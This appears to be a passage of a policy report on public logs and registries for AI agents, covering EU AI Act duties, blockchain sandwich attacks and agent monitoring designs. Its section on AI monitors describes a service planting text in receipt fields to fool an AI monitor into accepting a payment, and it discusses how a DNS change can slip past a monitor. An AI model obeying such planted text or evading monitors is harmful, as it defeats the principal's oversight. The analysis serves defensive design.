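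General-purpose agents are a harder case. Suppose the furniture maker tells its ordinary office agent to reject unsuitable applicants, although the agent's provider never meant it for hiring. Under Article 25, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the furniture maker would take on all of a provider's duties, probably without knowing it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to help the new one comply, unless the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Sellers of general-purpose agents therefore have a reason to put that exclusion in their terms. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, and creates no separate duties for agents.

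### Private logs with few required contents

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and let the provider monitor it after selling it and the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a hiring agent, the article doesn't specifically require the log to contain an applicant's score or the model version. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, but they were late, which the European Union gave as one reason for the postponement.

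*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and *Article 26* (European Commission) requires the same of deployers. The period must be at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control, so if the hiring agent runs on the software company's servers, the furniture maker may have no logs to keep.

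Many companies aren't ready for even this modest duty. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most medium-sized companies have retention policies, but they often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

None of the three articles requires hashes, signatures or an outside copy, so they don't stop a provider from keeping its log in a file that it can edit unnoticed. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for giving a regulator misleading information at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, but the regulator first has to discover that the information is misleading.

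### A public database of products

The provider of a system on the Annex III list must register it before putting it on the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the information required. Leaving out a few fields, the hiring agent's entry might look like this:

```
provider            the software company, with contact details
system              trade name and version of the hiring agent
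intended purpose    to score and reject job applications
data and logic      a short description
status              on the market
countries           Belgium, France, Germany
conformity          copy of the provider's signed declaration
instructions        electronic instructions for use
```

The provider's entry in the public database describes the product and covers every customer's use of it, but contains no individual decisions. It doesn't name the furniture maker, because only public authorities have to register as deployers. A city council that used the agent would have to link to the provider's entry and publish summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Other deployers may register voluntarily under recital 131, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, but the furniture maker has little reason to.

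The database should be better than most agent registries at identifying a legal person. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on what appears to be a trial site for the database, says providers must prove their identity before registering a system. The required documents vary by country.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there are shorter and omit the description of data and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. A police force must register its use of such a system, but it doesn't have to include the summaries that the city council must publish. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go in national registers instead.

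A provider that considers its system exempt under Article 6(3) must still register it. The Commission had proposed to drop this requirement. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators objected that it could create a loophole. Their objection had merit, because without these entries outsiders could not distinguish a provider that had claimed the exemption from one that had ignored the law.

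The final amendment kept the entries but removed two fields: the provider's summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption, and the list of countries where it offers the system. The public can still see which condition the provider relies on, but only national authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. It doesn't require the Commission to preserve old versions of an entry, and Annex VIII requires providers to keep their entries up to date. The software company could register an agent that "rejects unsuitable applicants" and, after a complaint, change the description to "suggests an order for reading applications". Someone with a copy of the old entry could spot the change but might be unable to prove it, as with the MCP Registry.

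The Commission could solve this with little work by publishing every past version of the database and putting a daily hash in a public log. An outside group could also log hashes of its own daily copies. Its hashes would prove that each copy existed by the time its hash was logged, but not that the copy matched the official page.

### A duty to register with nowhere to register

The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 12, 19, 26, 49 and 71, but it changed when some of them apply. The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

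Article 49 is in a different part of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so read literally, the law has required providers to register since 2 August 2026. But the database they must register in does not yet exist, and *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reported that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027.

A provider can probably wait to register without breaking the law, although the Omnibus does not say so explicitly. It postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as one yet. The database entry must also include a declaration that the system meets requirements that do not apply until December 2027. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists registration among the general duties of providers, which the Omnibus also postponed.

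Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. If even one unit is sold before then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but other systems have no final deadline. In April, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this could leave some of the most sensitive systems permanently outside the law.

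For the hiring agent, much depends on whether replacing its model counts as a significant change. It probably should, at least if the new model scores applicants differently. But the software company would decide this itself, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell when it has replaced the model.

### An applicant rejected by a hiring agent

Suppose the software company launches its hiring agent in January 2028, after the rules take effect. In March the furniture maker uses it to sort 200 applications for a bookkeeping job. At 09:14 on 6 March the agent gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 41 out of 100 and sends a rejection one minute later. The applicant suspects their age counted against them.

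| Record | Who holds it | Who may read it under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of the decision | Software company, furniture maker or both | Whoever holds it, the regulator, and an equality body through the regulator |
| Database entry for the agent | European Commission | Anyone |
| Notice that the furniture maker uses a high-risk system | Applicant | Applicant |
| Explanation of the decision | Furniture maker, which must give it on request | Applicant |

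An applicant who knew the agent's name could use the database to find out who sells it and what it is for, but not the reason for the score of 41. Article 86 lets the applicant ask the furniture maker to explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, but doesn't give them a right to see the log. Under data protection law, the applicant may be able to get some of their own data.

The applicant can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. This regulator can demand the log from the software company, and the furniture maker must cooperate. An equality body that needs the log for its work can request it from the regulator, which must obtain it from the companies if necessary. If the software company had also built the general-purpose model behind the agent, the EU's AI Office would supervise the company instead of the national regulator.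 AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy and seal records, and order a company to retain data.

These powers are useful only while the log exists. If the applicant complains in October, the software company may have lawfully deleted the log in September, six months after the rejection.

If the log survives, investigators can compare the applicant's score with the other 199. They might find that the agent marked down older people with similar experience, which nobody could have discovered from one rejection. The log may be less helpful if the furniture maker insists that a manager reviewed every decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak human oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to trace them. The one-minute gap between the score and the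 email would cast doubt on the manager's review, but a record of that review would be better evidence.

Investigators would also have to take the log largely on trust. If the software company had deleted a line in which the agent mentioned the applicant's age, the remaining lines might look normal.

### The five questions applied

| Question | Automatic logs | Public database |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits entries? | The system records events, but nobody submits them to an outside log | Providers, and public authorities that use the systems |
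| Who enforces inclusion? | Regulators | Regulators, and public authorities as customers |
| Who monitors? | Providers and deployers, with regulators looking on request | Anyone, except in the restricted section |
| What prevents equivocation? | No technical safeguard required | No technical safeguard required |
| What limits capture? | Regulators' powers to inspect | Legislators set the rules, and the Commission controls the database but maintains it with the member states |

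Public authorities come closest to the browser's role. Under Article 26, if the city council finds that a hiring agent is not in the database, it must not use the agent and must tell the provider or distributor. The council loses little by refusing, since it can buy another product. Private employers have no such duty, so an unregistered provider could keep selling to them until a regulator noticed. Fines for breaking most of the Act's rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

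Missing entries should be easier to find in the EU database than in the treaty register. A company that sells hiring software has to advertise it, so a competitor or journalist can compare the advertisements with the database. This doesn't work for a system that a company builds for its own use. It doesn't work for the automatic logs either, because outsiders rarely know which events should be in them. A rejected applicant knows that the rejection should be logged, but can't check whether it was.

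The software company could also give the regulator one version of its log and a court another. The Commission has less reason to show people different versions of the database, because it doesn't sell hiring software. It proposed removing the entries for exempt systems but couldn't do so on its own authority, whereas Google can change Chrome's rules for certificate logs whenever it wants.

### Access for regulators or for everyone

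There is a good case for keeping the hiring log confidential. Publishing it would expose 200 job applicants, most of whom never complained, and might teach future applicants how to tailor their applications to score well. A regulator can read the full log, while a public log would probably have to contain hashes or summaries. A regulator can also question the people involved and demand records that nobody thought to log. In the payment dispute, a regulator with these powers could have obtained records from both the software company and the payment service.

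But the usefulness of confidential records depends on the regulator that reads them, and the Omnibus lists delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons for postponing the rules. With a public record, someone else may notice what the responsible party misses. For example, outsiders reported the certificates for 1.1.1.1 after Cloudflare's own monitoring had failed.

Publication would be less effective for hiring decisions than for certificates. Cloudflare could recognise a certificate it had never requested, but a stranger who read that an applicant scored 41 could not tell whether the score was fair. Judging that would require the applications, the other scores and some knowledge of the job, all of which a regulator could obtain.

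Competitors, journalists and unions can check entries in the public database, for example by recognising a hiring agent whose provider claims that it only reformats documents. The same argument supports publishing some of what the Act hides about policing and asylum. Publishing how a system detects forged documents could help forgers, but it's harder to see the harm in publishing that the system exists and which agency uses it.

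Companies could also keep their logs confidential and still make later changes detectable. Each evening, the software company could put a hash of that day's hiring log in a public log. If a regulator obtained the 6 March hiring log in July, it could check that the company had not altered it since publishing the hash. As with the Agent Flight Recorder described earlier, the hashes would cost very little, but they could not replace records that the agent never made or that the company had deleted. Article 12 does not prevent companies from publishing such hashes now.

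## What happened when trading bots acted on fully public ledgers

Public blockchains publish every completed transaction, whereas European law lets only the companies and the regulator see a hiring agent's log. On Ethereum, anyone can look up each trade a bot has made, including the amount, the price and the address that paid. Most of these bots follow fixed rules and don't use an AI model. But they move money for a principal, act faster than anyone can supervise, and leave a complete record, so they show how full visibility affects automated agents and the people who deal with them.

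### A sandwich trade, step by step

Suppose a trader wants to buy $50,000 worth of a token on Ethereum. Her wallet sends a signed order to one computer in the network, which passes it on to the others. A new block of transactions appears about every 12 seconds. Until her order is included in a block, it waits in the public mempool, a pool of pending orders that anyone can watch. The order shows which token she wants, what she will pay, and the smallest number of tokens she will accept.

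Whoever assembles a block decides the order of the trades in it. *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) describes the extra profit from controlling that order, which traders call maximal extractable value (MEV). A common way to earn it is the sandwich attack, in which a bot buys just before the victim and sells just after.

The trader buys from a pool, a program that holds dollars and tokens and sets its price so that, ignoring fees, the number of dollars multiplied by the number of tokens stays the same after each trade. Suppose the pool starts with $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. If nobody interferes, her $50,000 brings the dollars to 1,050,000, so the tokens must fall to 952,381, and she gets the difference of 47,619. Other trades might reach the pool first, so she agrees to accept as few as 46,667 tokens, 2% less.

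A bot reads the order and pays to have its own two trades placed on either side of it:

| Step | Trade | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bot buys | $10,000 for 9,901 tokens | 1,010,000 | 990,099 |
| Trader buys | $50,000 for 46,703 tokens | 1,060,000 | 943,396 |
| Bot sells | 9,901 tokens for $11,009 | 1,048,991 | 953,297 |

The trader gets 916 fewer tokens than she would have without the bot, but still just more than her minimum, so the trade goes through. At the final price of about $1.10, the missing tokens are worth about $1,008, almost exactly the bot's gain. If she had been willing to accept only 0.5% fewer tokens than she expected, the bot could have spent no more than about $2,500 and would have taken roughly a quarter as much. But her order would then fail more often when the price moved for reasons other than a bot's trades.

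The bot may not keep much of its gain, because bots compete for places in the block. In The Block's *Jaredfromsubway.eth's MEV bot rakes in millions of dollars in three months*, a rival operator recalls paying 97% of the proceeds to validators, the parties that add blocks to the chain. Then a bot called jaredfromsubway began paying them 99.9%. At that rate, the bot in the example would keep about a dollar.

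Daian and co-authors' *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) was the first systematic study of such profits. It documented bots outbidding each other on fees to get an earlier place in the block, and named the profit "miner extractable value" because miners assembled Ethereum's blocks at the time. It also warned that if reordering became profitable enough, miners could earn more by rewriting recent blocks than by adding new ones. Outsiders could study the bots in this detail because the bidding was public.

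### Traders leave the public mempool

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.79 million sandwich attacks by 195 bots on publicly visible Ethereum trades between July 2023 and June 2026. The median profit was around $10.

That count depends heavily on how a sandwich bot is defined, even though every trade is on record. Some bots trade so often in both directions that a few of their trades look like sandwiches by chance, so Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots for which sandwiches made up at least 25% of their trades. A 33% threshold would have reduced the total to 0.76 million, mostly by excluding a single bot with 985,291 sandwiches. A 10% threshold would have raised it to 2.74 million.

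Traders responded by hiding their orders until they were in a block. They used private channels to send orders straight to the companies that assemble blocks, bypassing the public mempool. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the share of Ethereum token trades that appeared in the public mempool before reaching a block fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. Most of the rest were private, although gaps in the mempool archives leave some unclassified. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) found that the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025.

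Mancino and Rezzoli also followed 36,205 users after their first sandwich attack. Within 60 days, 37% had used a private channel for the first time, and the rate rose to 54% after a seventh attack. Private channels were growing quickly anyway, so some of these users would probably have switched without being attacked. Those who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't. Many victims traded again the same day. Mancino and Rezzoli take this as a sign that the victims either hadn't noticed the loss or accepted it as a cost of trading. Like Cloudflare with the certificates for 1.1.1.1, the victims often didn't read the public evidence, though they had the most reason to.

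Private channels hide an order while it is pending, but anyone can read the trade once it is in a block. Traders who used these channels still traded on the public ledger, but they stopped showing strangers their orders in advance.

### How private orders still leaked

Private channels did not stop the attacks. Heimbach and colleagues found that seven bots, which one party probably controls, carried out 30,607 sandwich attacks on private orders on Ethereum. The orders probably leaked through auctions that many private channels run. In these auctions, other traders see some details of an order and bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The user gets part of the winning bid, and the rules forbid trading ahead of the user.

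Two of these auctions withhold different information about an order. MEVBlocker publishes the order's identifying hash, but removes sensitive details and mixes in decoys. MEV-Share publishes selected details along with a hash of the identifying hash. If a user sends an order to both, a bot can hash each identifier from MEVBlocker and look for the result in MEV-Share's feed. A match proves that the order is real and lets the bot combine the details from both feeds. Of the attacked orders that Heimbach and colleagues could trace to an auction, 28% had been in both. They consider this kind of matching a plausible explanation for many attacks, but they can't show that bots did it.

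Another auction, Blink, shows the full order to traders it has approved, so its users have to trust them to behave well. Blink had handled 62% of the traced victims' orders, but again this doesn't prove that the leak came from there.

The problem was far larger on Solana, another blockchain, where Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million sandwiches with a gross profit of $383 million. Solana normally has no public mempool, and users send orders to the validators due to produce the next blocks. Wise (2026), in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades*, reports on an investigation that accuses validators of selling early access to pending trades, at prices starting around $1,000 a month. If that is right, validators could sell this access because the orders were not public.

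### Open positions and copied transactions

A completed trade can also expose its owner if it leaves a position open. Hyperliquid, an exchange for leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices, publishes every address's open positions. A trader who borrows heavily puts up only a small deposit, and the exchange automatically closes the position if losses use up that deposit. With 40 times leverage, a price move of about 2.5% against the trader is enough. Anyone who can see the position can work out the price that would trigger the closure and has a reason to push the market towards it.

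In March 2025, a trader on Hyperliquid used 40 times leverage to bet roughly $500 million that the price of bitcoin would fall. Other traders openly organised on social media to push the price up far enough to force the position closed. The price rose, and a smaller trader might have lost everything, but this one had enough spare cash to add several million dollars to the deposit. The trader got out within days with a profit of about $9 million.

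Bots also copy profitable transactions. In August 2020, Dan Robinson, a researcher at the investment firm Paradigm, tried to rescue about $12,000 in tokens that somebody had sent to the wrong place, where anyone who knew how could claim them. Robinson knew that bots watched the mempool for profitable transactions and resubmitted them with their own address as the recipient. He and his colleagues tried to disguise their transaction, but a bot still took the tokens.

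Copying works with completed transactions too, as long as the opportunity remains. In August 2022, a thief found a flaw in Nomad, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. Other people copied the thief's transaction from the public record, replaced the thief's address with their own and sent it again. Together they took about $190 million within hours.

### Three years of jaredfromsubway

Publicity did not deter jaredfromsubway, the best-known sandwich bot. It began in early 2023, and an early report by The Block attributed 238,000 attacks and more than 106,000 victims to it. The bot kept attacking traders for three more years. In May 2026 it used more than $1.14 million to get ahead of a trade of a few dollars by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). Nobody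 has publicly identified the operator.

The bot's largest known loss was a theft of about $7.5 million on 20 June 2026. Over several weeks, the thief had created 66 counterfeits of well-known tokens and paired them with fake pools that looked profitable. To trade there, the bot had to give the thief's programs permission to spend its real tokens. In small test trades, each permission was used up as expected and the bot made a little money. In larger trades, the programs left the permissions open, and the thief then used them all in a single transaction to take the money. The bot's three years of public trades would have been a good guide to the kinds of trades it would attempt.

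The fall in public sandwiches on Ethereum coincided with traders moving their orders out of public view, which is a simpler explanation than shame. The bots' operators had little to fear from exposure because their names were unknown and the pools were programs that accepted any valid trade from anyone. Publicity may still have discouraged other people from starting a sandwich bot, since someone who never started would not appear in the data.

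The record was more useful where somebody could impose a penalty. On Solana, Jito, a company whose software many validators use, banned groups of validators after data on sandwich attacks came out. Sandwich attacks averaged about 41,000 a day until January 2025, 26,000 through the rest of that year and 21,000 after the last round of bans in October. Changes in trading volume may explain part of the fall. The remaining attackers also became harder to spot. Some split their sales into several transactions or moved the tokens to a second account before selling, so that a program looking for one purchase and one sale by the same account would miss them.

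Researchers were good at linking accounts to each other but not to people. Heimbach and colleagues connected the seven Ethereum bots through similarities in their code and through the wallets that created and funded them. On Tron, another blockchain, nine of twelve bots received their first money from the same wallet within 38 days. This is strong evidence of a common owner, but it doesn't identify the owner. Analysts could also follow the money stolen from jaredfromsubway until the thief put part of it through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide their origin.

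### The Peraire-Bueno acquittal

In one case, prosecutors knew who was involved. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds in April 2023.

The brothers ran Ethereum validators. A validator often gets its block from a specialist builder through an intermediary called a relay. The relay shows the validator only a summary, called a header, and reveals the trades once the validator has signed it. This is supposed to stop the validator from reading the trades and rearranging them for its own benefit.

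The brothers placed orders as bait, and sandwich bots arranged to buy ahead of them. When one of the brothers' validators was due to add the next block, it signed a header containing false information, and a bug in the relay's software let the brothers see the trades before the block was final. They replaced the block with one in which they sold tokens to the bots at the inflated price, leaving the bots with tokens they could barely sell.

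Prosecutors charged the brothers with conspiracy and wire fraud. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the outcome. The jury deadlocked in November 2025. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers because the evidence did not show such a misrepresentation. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false information in the header did not affect what the relay did. Under a 1977 Supreme Court ruling, the government can't appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks, so this prosecution is almost certainly over.

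When Judge Clarke acquitted the brothers, she said she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), she described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use, and accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of the relay software's design.

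The blockchain preserved the trades but contained no rule against them. The sandwich bots had been trying to profit at the brothers' expense, and no market rule established which side was cheating.

Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court in that case also found no material misrepresentation, but overturned Eisenberg's two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. A blockchain records the time of a transaction but not the location of the person behind it.

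Agent logs could address the missing rule better if they recorded grants of authority as well as receipts. But a grant would not help with conduct that nobody had thought to forbid, which was the issue in the brothers' case.

### Completed actions, named companies and missing entries

A log that publishes an agent's actions only after they are complete would not allow sandwich attacks, but completed actions can still reveal what the agent will do next. On Base, another blockchain, some bots sandwiched traders without seeing pending orders, because the victims' behaviour was predictable. If the furniture maker's public receipts showed that it bought oak in the first week of every month, sawmills could raise prices just beforehand. The remaining budget in a shared log of timber promises resembles an open position on Hyperliquid. Delaying or encrypting entries would reduce this risk but make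 the log harder to check.

Tying each entry to a verified person or company would give victims someone to sue, which a blockchain address does not, but it would also expose honest companies. A sawmill reading a log of named agents would know which customer was short of oak, even though someone watching an Ethereum address may not know whose money it is.

The biggest difference is how complete the record is. A token trade on Ethereum is a change to the ledger, so no trade can happen without being recorded, and no browser or bank has to require bots to log their trades. Registering an agent under ERC-8004 works the same way, because the entry itself creates the registration, but the agent can act elsewhere without the ledger recording it.

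Heimbach and colleagues could count sandwich attacks by bots without the operators' cooperation, because every trade left a record on the ledger. But even on Solana, nobody could tell from the ledger why a trader had paid a validator $1,000.

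## Who would read the log, and what they could see

Every sandwich attack on Ethereum left a public record, but many victims never looked at it. Logs of AI agents would also need readers who know enough about an entry to tell if it is wrong.

### Who can recognise a wrong entry

| Entry | Natural monitor | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Owner of the domain | Did I register this agent? |
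| Authority grant | Principal | Did I give this permission? |
| Receipt | Principal | Did I ask for this, and for this amount? |
| Commitment | Anyone the agent has made a promise to | Has the agent promised the same thing to someone else? |

The domain owner has the easiest job because it can spot a false registration without knowing what the agent does. If the sawmill finds an agent registered at pay.sawmill.example that nobody there set up, either someone has broken into its website or DNS account or the registration authority has made a mistake.

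Finding the entry may be harder. In the April draft of the Agent Name Service (ANS) by Courtney and colleagues, each registration authority can have its own log, so the sawmill would have to search all of them. *Agent Name Service*, a longer design document for the same system, describes a feed of log entries, which readers can filter by provider or time but not by domain. Filtering by its own provider number wouldn't help the sawmill, because the authority would normally give an impostor a different number. The sawmill would have to read the whole feed or rely on a directory that indexes it. Reading the whole feed is practical. The design allows for 1,000 registrations an hour at each authority, or 24,000 a day, and a program could search that many for a name in seconds.

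A small furniture maker can recognise a grant in the log that it never made, but a company with thousands of agents may not know which grants its own staff have made. The company would need its own list of grants and a program to compare that list with the log.

Anyone can add up the promises in a commitment log, but few people have a reason to keep doing so. Sawmill A's promise ranks first, so later promises don't threaten it. Sawmill C needs to know the total, but only before it accepts a deal. Most people would therefore read the log when about to make a deal, and if C forgot to check, nobody else would be likely to warn it.

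Receipts are the hardest entries to judge. A stranger who reads that an agent paid a sawmill $12,000 on 4 May can't tell that the bill was for $1,200. The stranger can only compare entries, for example to see whether a payment exceeded the limit in the agent's grant or whether the agent placed an order after the grant expired. The $12,000 payment would pass both checks. If the log contained actions but no grants, the stranger couldn't make either check.

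### The Agent Integrity Monitor

ANS also has its own monitoring program, the Agent Integrity Monitor, which compares an agent's public records with what the registration authority logged. According to the design document, the monitor looks up the agent's DNS records, then connects to the agent and compares the agent's server certificate with the fingerprint in the log. If the agent's operator publishes a "trust card", a signed and extended version of the agent card, the monitor also hashes it and compares the result with the logged hash. If the agent claims a company code, the monitor checks the signature on the credential and whether the code is still active.

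Most agents don't have a trust card, so the monitor checks only their DNS records and certificates. If an operator publishes a card but didn't submit its contents at registration, the monitor compares later fetches with the first card it fetched, so a card that was already wrong would pass every time.

The April draft includes a sample report of a failed check, in which the agent's DNS record led to a card on a malicious site instead of the agent's own. Suppose a thief gets into the sawmill's DNS account at nine on Monday morning and makes the same change. The target for detecting DNS changes is 24 hours, so the monitor may not detect it until Tuesday morning. If the thief restores the record on Monday evening, the monitor may never detect it. The design document treats the monitor as a source of alerts and relies mainly on revoking certificates, which should take effect within five minutes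 but requires someone to know that there is a reason to revoke.

Monitors can't revoke anything themselves. If they could, a dishonest monitor could shut down a competitor's agent with a false report, and an intruder who took over an honest monitor could shut down thousands of agents. Monitors publish signed findings, and the registration authority repeats the check once several monitors agree. Monitors also have to distinguish a mismatch from a failure to connect, so that a network fault isn't mistaken for tampering.

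In the April draft, the authority then logs a suppression event and directories remove the agent, while in the design document it logs only a warning. The agent stays active, its certificates and DNS records don't change, and independent scoring services lower its score. Keeping the agent active protects honest operators from false alarms, but customers' agents that don't check the score could keep following the thief's record. Neither document sets a deadline for the authority to act on the reports.

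It is also unclear how independent the monitors would be. The design document calls the monitor the "verification worker" of the registration authority (RA) in one place and "external to the RA" in another. If the authority runs every monitor, several matching reports are little better evidence than one. Outside monitors would be better, but they would need a reason to do the work. The ANS documents from November may have changed some of these details.

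### AI systems as monitors

An AI system could read far more entries than a person. Figuera discusses a 2025 proposal by Abhivansh Gupta for "audit agents", which read another agent's plans and outputs and look for differences between them. Figuera suggests that audit agents could use Sello receipts as evidence. Figuera also proposes comparing receipts with the agent's own account of what it did, but has not implemented this comparison.

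An ordinary program could do much of that work. If an agent's own record includes a payment that has no matching receipt, the program can flag the difference without understanding the payment. An AI system would be more useful for deciding whether a payment made sense, but with only the public log it would know no more than any other outsider. It would need the bill, the furniture maker's instructions and the key that decrypts the receipts, so it would have to work for the furniture maker.

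False alarms could also make the monitor useless. Suppose an agent makes 60,000 calls a month, one of them wrong, and the monitor flags 1% of the correct ones. The furniture maker would get about 600 false alarms for each real one, and would probably stop reading them. If the monitor checked only the agent's twenty payments a month, the same error rate would produce one false alarm every five months.

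Some entries also contain text written by the parties the monitor is supposed to check. Sello, for example, lets a service add its own fields to a receipt. A dishonest service could fill them with text meant to mislead an AI monitor, such as a note that the owner has already approved the payment. Giving the monitor only fixed fields, such as amounts and dates, would be safer.

### A month of Sello receipts

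A Sello receipt leaves the service's key number and the hash of the agent's token unencrypted, and the log adds the time at which it received the entry. With the registry of service keys, an observer can turn the key numbers into names. If the furniture maker's agent used one token throughout May, the observer might see this:

```
token hash 9c41...
payment service            20 receipts    1 to 29 May
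sawmill A                   4 receipts    1 to 11 May
sawmill B                   6 receipts    14 to 29 May
commercial estate agent     3 receipts    20 to 27 May
```

The observer can guess that a customer of sawmill A switched to sawmill B in the middle of the month and may be about to move premises, but doesn't know what the agent bought, what it paid or whom it works for.

Sawmill A can find out who that customer is. The agent showed A the token with every order, so A can hash the token and search the log for the hash. A would learn that the furniture maker had gone to B three days after its last order with A. The encryption protects the furniture maker's business better from the log operator than from its own suppliers.

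Figuera acknowledges that anyone with a token can find all its receipts, and requires tokens to contain enough randomness that outsiders can't guess them. Figuera also suggests private information retrieval, which lets someone search a database without revealing the query to its operator. That would hide the furniture maker's searches from the log operator, but it wouldn't stop sawmill A from searching.

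A separate token for each service would work better. Sawmill A could then find only its own receipts, and outsiders would see four hashes with no obvious connection. But the furniture maker would have to keep more tokens, and an observer might still link a sawmill's receipt to a payment logged a few seconds later.

These patterns can be more sensitive for individuals. Flanagan worries that services could link different parts of a person's life, such as managing an illness and looking for a new contract without telling current clients. A readable log of grants could reveal more than a log of actions, because a grant also records the person's limits and sometimes their reasons. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airline websites with instructing an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out.

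### Guessing what is behind a hash

A log could publish only hashes of its entries, but a hash doesn't hide contents that someone can guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of this line:

```
pay sawmill.example 1200.00 USD 2026-05-04
```

An outsider who knows the format, the sawmill and the date can find the amount by trying every value from one cent to $100,000 until the hash matches the one in the log. That takes at most ten million hashes, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. A job applicant's score would be even easier to find, since there are only 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100.

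The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the line before hashing it. The outsider would then have to guess the salt as well, which is impossible in practice if it has 128 random bits. The furniture maker can give the line and the salt to anyone it wants to convince.

Entries need a salt even if the log operator keeps the entries private, because inclusion proofs contain hashes of other entries. In the eight-entry log at the start, the proof for entry 3 includes H(4). Without a salt, whoever receives that proof can test guesses about entry 4, which may belong to a competitor.

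### What each method hides, and from whom

| Method | What it hides from outsiders | Who can't check the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entry | Nothing | Nobody is excluded |
| Bare hash | Contents that are hard to guess | Anyone who has neither the original nor a correct guess |
| Salted hash | The contents | Anyone without the original and the salt |
| Encryption to the owner | The contents, but not the fields left readable | Everyone except the owner |
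| Delayed publication | Recent entries | The public, until the delay ends |
| Selective disclosure | Fields the holder doesn't reveal | Anyone who needs one of those fields |

Encryption is a poor way to protect authority grants because it can hide forgeries from the principal. If someone forges a grant in the furniture maker's name, they can encrypt it with their own key, and the furniture maker will never know it exists. The principal's name therefore has to be searchable, although the log could still hide the spending limits. A bare hash of the name would allow an exact search, since the furniture maker could hash its own name and look for a match. Hashing the names in identity records, however, would prevent the sawmill from finding look-alike domains, because similar names have completely different hashes.

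Delayed publication suits receipts best. The furniture maker could receive its receipts at once, and the public could see them three months later, when they would be less useful to anyone hoping to trade ahead of the furniture maker. The same delay would make a commitment log useless to sawmill C, which needs today's total. If grants were delayed too, a forger would have three months before the principal could find the forgery.

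With selective disclosure, the log holds a separate salted hash for each field, and whoever has the original can reveal some fields and withhold others. Sawmill C could see the size of an earlier promise without learning that it went to sawmill A. But the agent could withhold an inconvenient field, so C would need to know which fields to require.

Figuera also suggests encrypting each receipt to both the owner and a regulator, so that the regulator could read it during an audit without the owner's help. This would help when the owner is under investigation, but anyone who stole the regulator's key could read every receipt encrypted to it. Figuera has not built this either.

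### Permanent entries and the right to erasure

EU data protection law often gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but an append-only log can't delete an entry without breaking its proofs. The law protects individuals, so this conflict often doesn't arise for an entry about a company, but it may if the entry names a sole trader, the employee who signed a grant or a rejected job applicant.

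In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines deal mainly with systems that many participants maintain together, and parts of them don't cover a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself. A public log with one operator is a slightly different case, but the same data protection law and much of the guidelines' reasoning apply to it.

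The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase personal data. Whoever is responsible for the data must plan for erasure from the start, or they may have to delete the whole blockchain.

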